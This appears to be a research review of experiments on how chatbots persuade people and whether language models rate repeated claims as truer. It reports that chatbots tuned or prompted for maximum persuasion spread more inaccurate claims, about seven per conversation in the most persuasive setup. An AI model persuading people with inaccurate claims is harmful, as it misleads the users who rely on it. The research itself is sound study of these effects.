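The second model's agreement still raises the chance, but by only 10 percentage points instead of 36. An experiment could show people the same answer from one model or from several, tell some of them that the models learned from the same text, and test whether those people give the agreement less weight.

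## What makes chatbots persuasive, and what could repetition and fluency add?

Chatbots change political attitudes most when they fill a conversation with factual claims. The main experiments varied the model, its training and the strategy it followed. They did not vary repetition or ease of reading, so any claim that these affected the results is an inference.

### Three experiments on political persuasion

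*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 42,357 adults in the UK. The total is usually given as 76,977 because some people are counted more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for it. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

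GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 persuaded people more in conversation than with a single 200-word message, by 2.94 and 3.60 points respectively. Hackenburg and colleagues describe these as gains of 41 and 52 per cent, but their accepted manuscript lists the effect of GPT-4o's message as 6.1 points, which would make GPT-4o's gain 48 per cent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue, because seven turns of conversation also contain more text and more arguments than one short message. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

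The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight strategies. The most persuasive instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence, which shifted attitudes by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing, both did worse than the plain instruction. These two strategies might work better when a person uses them, for instance if people find a chatbot's sympathy unconvincing.

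Giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64). *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had suggested a larger role for personalisation. In that study's online debates, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information about the other person, but not detectably so without it. The two results could both be right, since the studies used different models and formats. But the 0.43-point estimate comes from a larger sample and is much more precise, and it suggests that personalisation explains little of why chatbots persuade.

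Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. Two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so later training can matter more than size.

### Training a chatbot to persuade

The researchers also tried two kinds of training aimed at persuasion. In one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which was not significant.

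The other method used a reward model, like the ones developers fit to people's preferences, but trained to predict persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted it to 56,283 conversations whose effect on the listener they knew. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model R picked the one it expected to persuade most:

$$\text{reply} = \arg\max_k R(\text{conversation so far},\ \text{candidate}_k)$$

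This raised the effect of the open models by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. It made a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the company-trained models wrote candidates that were too alike for the choice to matter much. A simple calculation shows why that would limit the gain. Suppose the candidates' true persuasiveness follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's predictions correlate with it at ρ. The expected gain from choosing the best-scoring of 12 replies is then

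$$\text{gain} \approx 1.63\,\rho\,\sigma$$

If the candidates vary half as much, the gain halves, however good the reward model is.

The reward model scores replies only on their predicted persuasiveness. Choosing replies by this score could lead a chatbot to use repetition or smooth wording without anyone intending it, though the experiment didn't test whether this happened.

### Persuasion and accuracy

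Most of the methods that raised persuasion also lowered accuracy. A model with web search rated the accuracy of each factual claim, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). Overall, it rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when the model followed the instruction to give information and 78 per cent otherwise. Using the reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 percentage points. Training them to imitate earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but had little effect on persuasion.

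The researchers also used machine learning to find the combination of model, training and strategy that should be most persuasive. Conversations using that combination shifted attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They averaged 22.5 factual claims, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. This amounts to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

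False claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people change their minds. Telling a large Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger support comes from comparing all the conditions, since those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims.

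### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues define information density as the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, regardless of the conversation's length. Across the eight strategies, those that produced more claims also persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.77 (interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). An earlier preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reported a correlation of 0.76 (0.05 to 0.99).

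The interval for the correlation covers only eight strategies, so it is wide enough to be compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one. The slope is more precise, but it doesn't show that adding one claim to a conversation would increase persuasion by 0.30 points. Chatbots used randomly assigned strategies, so the strategies caused the differences in persuasion. However, an instruction to give facts can also make replies longer, more orderly and more expert in tone.

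Suppose, for example, that each claim directly adds 0.10 points, each extra 50 words add 0.20, and strategies that produce one more claim also produce 50 more words. The slope would still be 0.30 points per claim, although two thirds of it would come from length:

$$0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30$$

Other results also suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. The reward model increased the open models' claims by 1.15 per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32-point gain. Unless extra claims matter more in models that make few of them, most of the gain must come from other features of the chosen replies, such as better arguments, clearer wording or a more suitable tone.

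Extra claims explain more of the gain in the most persuasive combination. It produced about 17 more claims than the average conversation, which would predict 5.1 of its 6.5 extra points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between conditions, or 75 per cent among the company-trained models.

### Evidence or a sign of a strong case?

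People may weigh the claims as evidence. Someone who learns that a policy worked in three countries has better reason to support it than someone who learns that it worked in one. But a listener might also be persuaded by the number of claims without weighing any of them, treating it as the kind of surface cue that the elaboration likelihood model describes.

A larger number of claims also gives a chatbot more chances to find the argument that a particular listener cares about. If each claim has a small chance p of being that argument, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is

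$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each claim has an independent 5 per cent chance of persuading the listener, the chance that at least one does is 46 per cent after 12 claims and 85 per cent after 37. The listener could weigh that one argument carefully and ignore the others.

Adding weak claims should make a chatbot more persuasive if people respond to the number of claims, but should do little if they judge each claim on its merits. The three experiments can't show which explanation is right, because they did not vary the quality of claims separately from their number.

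Someone who can't check a false statistic may still weigh it as evidence, just as a juror may carefully weigh false testimony. People's insensitivity to accuracy therefore shows that they lacked the knowledge to reject false claims, not that they ignored what the claims said and relied on a surface cue.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

On average, language models have been about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled direct comparisons and found a difference of g = 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, although results varied a lot between studies. Newer models have done better in conversation.

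The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several recent models with people over 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the political topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The models, following an instruction to give information, still shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They beat randomly recruited members of the public by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

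For the next experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their messages became longer and contained more claims, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

The researchers then limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters', sent about as slowly. Its replies fell from 294 to 55 words on average, with a delay of about 92 seconds. Its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned dropped by about 12 points each, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood dropped by 6 to 7.

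This experiment shows that the AI's advantage depends on writing a lot quickly. It doesn't show whether length, speed or the number of claims is responsible, because the limits changed all three together. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, long messages that arrive at once may also give people less opportunity to think of objections. Persuasion that works this way would owe little to how easy the messages are to read, and might even depend on there being too much to take in.

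Two further analyses suggest that the number of claims matters more than length or confident wording, though neither comes from random assignment. When the researchers included the number of claims and the number of words in the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. Extreme words such as "totally" accounted for a small part of Claude's advantage in the chat-based quiz described earlier, but they did not explain the AI's advantage here, where it used fewer of them than people did.

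Across 13 conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75 per cent. These figures are based on group averages, and the groups differed in many other ways. A champion debater makes more claims than a random volunteer, but probably also chooses better ones. The researchers accept that their data can't show whether claims work as evidence, as a surface cue or by giving the persuader more chances to find the right argument.

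The team contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes based on surface cues fade sooner, so Hackenburg and colleagues take the AI's slightly better retention as a sign that people evaluated its messages at least as thoroughly as the human persuaders'. This evidence is thin because the intervals around the later effects are wide. The AI could have kept anywhere from 3 to 26 per cent of its original effect, and the human persuaders from nothing to 26 per cent.

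### From attitudes to action

In the team's last experiment, people talked to either an AI or a professional canvasser about the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, compared with a conversation on another subject. The team instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

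Facts about a political issue seem to change behaviour less than they change attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared how chatbot strategies affected both attitudes and actions, such as signing a petition. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but the worst for getting people to act. People who felt they had learned more from a strategy changed their attitudes more, but were no more likely to act.

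These results limit what information density can explain. Facts may persuade someone that a policy is good without giving them a reason to act, whereas facts about what a donation achieves are already reasons to give. The results also mean that an experiment on repetition or ease of reading would need to measure behaviour directly.

### Removing the facts or halving the length

Experiments on conspiracy theories provide a more selective test. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A model then summarised the theory in one statement. People rated the statement's truth from 0 to 100, discussed the theory with a chatbot that argued against it, and rated the statement again. The first experiment, with 1,290 people and GPT-4, changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

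In the standard version, average belief fell by 10.9 points. It fell by only 3.8 when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, and by 11.6 when the chatbot was told to inform people rather than persuade them. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on the chatbot's facts and arguments, not on an explicit aim to persuade. But the version without facts also told more stories and made more appeals to empathy, so the missing evidence may not explain the whole difference. We also can't use this comparison to separate the effect of evidence from that of a surface cue, because removing the claims removes both.

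The short version is more useful for that question. The researchers told the chatbot to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This halved their length but removed only about a third of the claims. Belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the standard version. The table compares this with the limits on the AI in the debater experiments, where the word counts are estimates from average message length and number of turns.

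| Conversation | Words | Claims | Claims per 100 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political, standard | about 1,910 | 37 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| Political, short and slow | about 350 | 12 | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| Conspiracy, standard | 1,226 | 26.2 | 2.1 | 10.9 |
| Conspiracy, short | 588 | 17.7 | 3.0 | 13.8 |

In both experiments the shorter replies made more claims for their length, but only the political chatbot became less persuasive. Claim density therefore can't explain the results by itself. The political chatbot lost a larger share of its claims, and it also had to reply slowly.

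If each claim added 0.30 points, the short conspiracy conversations should have been about 2.6 points less effective than the standard ones. After adjustment for people's initial beliefs, they were 2.7 points more effective, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more, which excludes the predicted loss. But each extra claim may add less than the one before. If the number of claims explained the whole political difference, each doubling would add about 2.6 points, and the short conspiracy conversations should have been 1.5 points less effective, which is right at the edge of the interval.

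The result is modest evidence against the idea that length impresses people. It fits better with the idea that people weigh the claims, because a chatbot that must be brief can drop its weakest points first. Shorter replies may also have been easier to read, which could have partly offset the lost evidence. Costello and colleagues designed the comparison to detect only large differences, of about six or seven points, so smaller effects in either direction remain possible.

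They also found somewhat larger effects among people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence, as one would expect if people were weighing the claims. But this finding comes from an earlier experiment that measured open-mindedness about 12 days after the conversation, and the statistical support for it was weak.

The second experiment, with GPT-5.2, compared conversation with a single tailored message. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a message and 1.4 in a control group. The message had an estimated 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58 to 101 per cent. This is compatible with the political experiments, where conversation's gains of 41 and 52 per cent over a message imply that messages had about 71 and 66 per cent of its effect. Conversation seems to help, but most of the effect doesn't require it, and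 so doesn't require repetition from one turn to the next, though a long message could still contain repetition.

Suspicion may make chatbots less persuasive, as it did with the newspaper interview about microcredit. Costello and colleagues found no significant loss of persuasion when they told people that the chatbot would try to change their minds, but their estimate allowed for a loss of up to six points. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. The study used Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 persuasion prompt with a newer model, which made 2.01 claims per message instead of 0.70. If newer models generally make more claims, they may be more persuasive than the 2025 results suggest.

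### What repetition and easy reading could add

Some of the apparent effect of information density could come from repetition. In the 2025 experiments, software extracted claims from each of the chatbot's messages separately, so a statistic repeated in three replies might count as three claims, although the listener had learned only one fact. If chatbots that make more claims also restate more of them, the slope of 0.30 points per claim would combine the effects of new information and repetition. Researchers could check this in the existing transcripts by grouping claims with the same meaning and counting each group once.

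Repetition could also help people remember claims in a long conversation, but restating an argument too often may lower agreement, as it did when Cacioppo and Petty repeated a recorded argument.

Easy wording could make information more persuasive by helping people understand more claims before they lose interest, or by making each claim feel truer regardless of its quality. Either effect could have contributed to the persuasive gain from the reward model in the open models, since the number of claims explained little of that gain.

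In the chatbot experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length of the answers nor their Flesch reading-ease score predicted how much people were persuaded. However, the experimenters did not vary readability separately, and it changed along with the features they did vary. Within each condition the correlations were no larger than 0.18, but with roughly 100 people per condition, the study would have reliably detected only correlations of about 0.28 or more. It also measured objective readability rather than how easy the answers felt to read.

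A brief search found no experiment that varied the number of claims people read while keeping the text the same length. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied the length of persuasive text and found that longer text persuaded more, but its readers were language models.

An experiment could separate length, repetition and new information with four versions of the same case:

| Version | Different claims | Times each appears | Length |
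|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12 | 1 | Short |
| Padded with neutral text | 12 | 1 | Long |
| Repeated | 12 | 3 | Long |
| Full | 36 | 1 | Long |

Comparing the padded version with the short one would show the effect of length, comparing the repeated version with the padded one would show what repetition adds, and comparing the full version with the repeated one would show what new claims add. If people respond only to the apparent number of claims, the repeated version should persuade about as well as the full one. Writing each version in easier and harder wording would also test the effect of readability.

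Belief changes in the standard conspiracy conversations had a standard deviation of about 21 points. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 1,700 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point difference. The 2025 political experiments had more than enough participants to have included such a test.

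## Do language models themselves rate repeated claims as truer?

Some language models rate a claim as truer after it has appeared several times earlier in the same conversation, and others don't. Researchers have tested only a few models directly, and most of those were small.

The question matters partly because some researchers use language models in place of people to study how misinformation spreads. They build artificial social networks whose simulated users read, share and comment on posts. If these users respond to repetition differently from people, the results may be wrong. The question also matters in ordinary use. An assistant that searches the web may find the same false claim on ten sites, and if it rates the claim as truer for that reason, it may pass the error on to its user.

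### The first test, with GPT-3

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct test in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, with 1,000 people in the UK and 1,000 simulated participants. Each simulated participant was a separate run of a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired. The team wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant rated 32 of them on a six-point scale, each for either truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was). They then rated a second set of 32, half of which had appeared in the first.

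GPT-3 keeps no memory between requests, so two separate requests could not have shown an effect. The team therefore began the second request with the earlier statements and ratings. People had to remember what they had read, whereas GPT-3 had the earlier statements in its input when it produced the new ratings.

GPT-3 and people both rated a statement as truer if they had already rated it on a different scale. For a statement rated neutral when new, the increase was 0.54 points for GPT-3 (interval 0.22 to 0.95) and 0.26 for people (0.12 to 0.39). Repetition had no significant effect on ratings of interest, importance or sentiment for either GPT-3 or people. GPT-3's intervals for those three scales all end at or below 0.20, just below the 0.22 where its interval for truth begins, so the increase seems specific to truth.

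The effect disappeared in both groups when the first rating was also about truth. This matches the human experiments described earlier, in which judging truth at the first encounter largely removed the effect. But GPT-3's input included its own earlier truth rating, so it could repeat that rating just by copying the number.

GPT-3's results matched people's more closely on average than on individual statements. GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the highest possible, while people gave it 2.0. The effect of repetition also varied more from statement to statement in GPT-3 than in people.

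### Four models in a simulated news feed

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* used the same 100 statements to test four newer models: Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Bouleimen and colleagues told each model to act as a Twitter user and showed it five feeds of four posts. The model could share each post, comment on it or do nothing. One statement appeared in all five feeds and 15 others once each. With the feeds still in its input, the model then rated the repeated statement and three that had not appeared before on a seven-point scale.

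The team tested every statement with ten different sets of surrounding posts and on all four scales, and ran each combination three times. They also ran three of the models at two temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is), but temperature made no significant difference. The tests produced 336,000 ratings, of which the team discarded 155. This is less evidence than it seems, because the three runs of each combination gave nearly identical ratings.

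The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones.

| Scale | Gemma | Qwen | Llama | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |

Gemma's ratings of repeated posts rose on all four scales but most for truth, which Bouleimen and colleagues interpret as a genuine illusory truth effect. Qwen's ratings also rose on all four, but more for importance than for truth, and the researchers call this a mere exposure effect. GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth and rated repeated posts less interesting. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, though at the higher temperature only the fall in sentiment was significant.

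The increases in Gemma's and Qwen's truth ratings are close to those seen in people. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, five exposures raised people's truth ratings by 0.73 points on a six-point scale, although they gave those ratings a week later.

The term "mere exposure" is used more loosely here than in research on people, because none of the four scales measures liking. Even the sentiment scale rates only how cheerful a statement is. For anyone simulating misinformation, the label matters less than the truth ratings, which rose as much for Qwen as for Gemma.

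### How the effect depends on the first rating

An average can hide differences between plausible and implausible statements. Bouleimen and colleagues therefore also fitted a line for each model and scale, adapting a method from Griffin and colleagues:

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + (r-4)\times\text{tilt}$$

Here r is a statement's average rating when new, r′ is its average rating when repeated, and 4 is the midpoint of the scale. The offset is how much repetition raises the rating of a statement that starts at the midpoint. The tilt shows how that rise changes with the starting rating, and a negative tilt means low-rated statements gain more than high-rated ones.

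For Gemma's truth ratings at the higher temperature, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt −0.365. A statement that Gemma rated 2 ("probably false") when new would therefore get

$$r' = 2 + 0.868 + (2-4)\times(-0.365) \approx 3.6$$

This is a rise of 1.6 points, almost to "uncertain". A statement that started at 4 would rise by 0.87 points, and one that started at 6 would rise by 0.14.

The human evidence on this pattern is mixed. Griffin and colleagues found a weaker trend in the same direction among people (−0.15), but in Shechter and Klauer's experiment, repetition had its smallest effect on implausible falsehoods. A simulation that used Gemma could therefore exaggerate how much repetition increases belief in the least plausible claims.

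The fitted lines also weaken the case that Gemma's effect is specific to truth. Its offset for importance was 0.882, slightly larger than its offset for truth, so repetition raises both ratings about equally for statements that start at the midpoint. The average rise was larger for truth mainly because new statements started lower on that scale (3.78) than on the importance scale (4.52), and low ratings rise more. Putting those averages into the two equations gives rises of 0.95 for truth and 0.60 for importance, close to the paper's estimates of 0.96 and 0.58 at that temperature. Gemma's effect still looks larger for truth than for interest, where the offset was 0.348.

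The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of these differences. The main analysis treated near-identical runs as separate observations and assumed that repetition affects every statement equally. In that analysis, Gemma's average rise in truth ratings has a margin of error of about 0.05 points. The fitted line uses one average per statement, and its offset has a margin of about 0.22.

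### What the simulated feed leaves open

The experiment compared five exposures with none, so it can't show whether the first exposure matters most, as it does for people. It also didn't separate the effect of repetition from that of the models' own earlier actions. In the paper's sample conversation, the model shared the repeated post twice before rating it. Those actions stayed in the model's input, so a high truth rating may partly reflect consistency with having shared the post. Researchers could test this by fixing the model's response to every repeated post as "do nothing".

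The posts had no account names, so five appearances could mean one account posting five times or five people making the same claim. If five people had made the claim independently, rating it as truer would be reasonable.

Differences between the feeds of surrounding posts accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in ratings, and differences between statements for about 24 per cent. Repetition, the choice of model and the choice of scale together explained only 6.4 per cent. For the ten statements that the team classed as opinions rather than facts, Gemma's rise in truth ratings disappeared and half of Qwen's remained, but ten statements are too few to support a firm conclusion.

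All four models are small. Three have between four and eight billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and GPT-5-nano is the smallest version of GPT-5. Bouleimen and colleagues chose small models because these run quickly enough for simulations with many users. After a pilot, they dropped three models, including one trained to reason step by step, whose answers were too long or in the wrong format. The results are therefore weak evidence about larger models or models that reason before answering.

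### Related tests of bias and false information

A brief search found no other direct test of the illusory truth effect in language models. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the effect among 11 categories of bias, but has only one set of tests for each broad family of biases. For the family that includes illusory truth, the tests measured whether a model's choice between two answers changed with their order. It did in 30 per cent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B and 66 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. These results show that presentation can affect a model's judgment, but they don't show whether repetition does.

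Other researchers have repeatedly put false information into a model's input and checked whether its answers changed. According to Bouleimen and colleagues, Fastowski and Kasneci found in 2024 that this made models less certain and could change correct answers. Llama-2-13b quickly became less accurate, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o resisted. Geng and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 per cent after ten rounds of discussion.

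Discussions contain arguments as well as repetition, so a model may change its answer because of a new argument. Even a false statement with no supporting argument can change an answer the first time it appears, if the model treats its input as a source of facts. To isolate the effect of repetition, an experimenter would have to compare the model's answers after one appearance of a claim with its answers after several, without adding new information.

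### Similar ratings can have different causes

Psychologists most often explain the effect in people by a feeling of ease, which nobody has shown that language models have. A measurable counterpart in models is lower surprisal, since a sentence that has already appeared in a model's input usually becomes more predictable to it. Griffin and colleagues suggest that a model's internal activity might indicate whether a statement has appeared before, and that this signal might influence the truth rating. Their experiment measured only the ratings, so it can't show whether this happens.

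They also suggest that a model may reproduce a pattern from its training text. People often repeat statements and later call them true, and a model that predicts text could learn the association. The training text probably also includes descriptions of the illusory truth effect, so a model might produce the expected result because the prompt resembles a well-known experiment. When researchers tell a model to act as a social media user, its rating may be a prediction of what such a user would say. The same model might give a different rating if asked to check a fact.

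Finding a signal for repetition inside a model would not be enough to show that it causes higher truth ratings. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect other biases from a model's internal activity. Their first classifiers were more than 99 per cent accurate, but they detected only an extra instruction that appeared in half of the prompts. A classifier for repetition could similarly detect that a statement had appeared before, even if the repetition had no effect on the truth rating.

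A stronger test would be to change the signal and check whether the rating changes. Huang and colleagues did this for the biases they studied by subtracting a pattern from the model's internal activity, which reduced bias by 26 to 32 per cent. However, subtracting random patterns also reduced bias, and the identified patterns did only 1.6 per cent better. An intervention can therefore change a model's answers without showing what normally produces them.

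A model can encounter repeated claims in its input or in its training data. In both experiments on the illusory truth effect, the repeated statement was in the model's input, and its influence ends when a new conversation begins without that text. Repetition in training data changes the model itself, so it can affect every later conversation. If 90 documents give a false date for an event and 10 give the correct one, a model that simply matched those frequencies would give the false date 90 per cent of the time. Developers can reduce the problem by removing duplicates and favouring reliable sources.

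Huang and colleagues cite work by McKenna and colleagues as evidence that models can be very confident in false information that was common in their training data. This resembles the illusory truth effect, but a claim's frequency in training data can also be useful evidence that it is true if the documents are independent. Griffin and colleagues considered training GPT-3 further on some of their statements, but decided that this would be more like learning facts at school than like the usual illusory truth experiment. Their statements were not available online, so the models are less likely to have learned the exact sentences, though the training data may have covered the same facts.

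### What simulated readers can show about people

The choice of model can determine the result of a simulation. Repetition would make a false claim much more believable with Gemma but have no effect with GPT-5-nano. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest Gemma as the closest match to people among the four models. But if researchers choose a model because it shows the illusory truth effect, its results can't count as new evidence that repetition influences people. They would first need to check whether the model also reproduces other findings about people, such as smaller gains from each further repetition and lower ratings for claims they had earlier learned were false.

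Griffin and colleagues ran such a check in a second experiment, using GPT-3 to simulate a study by Bos and colleagues. In that study, 7,286 people in 15 countries read a news article about falling purchasing power. Some versions of the article blamed politicians, immigrants or both. The human study tested 12 effects of this framing on how far readers agreed with the article and how willing they were to act on it.

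| | Significant in people | Not significant in people |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in GPT-3 | 3 | 3 |
| Not significant in GPT-3 | 2 | 4 |

Only half of the effects that GPT-3 showed were significant in people. The three shared effects had the same direction, but this match is weaker evidence because GPT-3's training data may have included the human study, which appeared in 2020. The shared effects were also between four and eight times as large in GPT-3. For example, blaming immigrants surprisingly made the article less persuasive in both cases, but it lowered agreement by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale in the simulation and by 0.12 in people.

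GPT-3's answers also varied about half as much as people's, even though the team gave each simulated participant a different age, nationality and set of political views. Dividing an effect by this smaller spread would exaggerate its standardised size even further. Running more simulated participants would give a more precise estimate of the model's behaviour but add no information about people.

Simulated readers are more useful for planning experiments. Griffin and colleagues spent about $200 on the simulated version of their repetition experiment and a few thousand dollars on the human version. At that price, researchers could try dozens of warnings about false claims on several models and then test the most promising warnings on people. They should also test a few that did badly in the simulation, in case those work on people.
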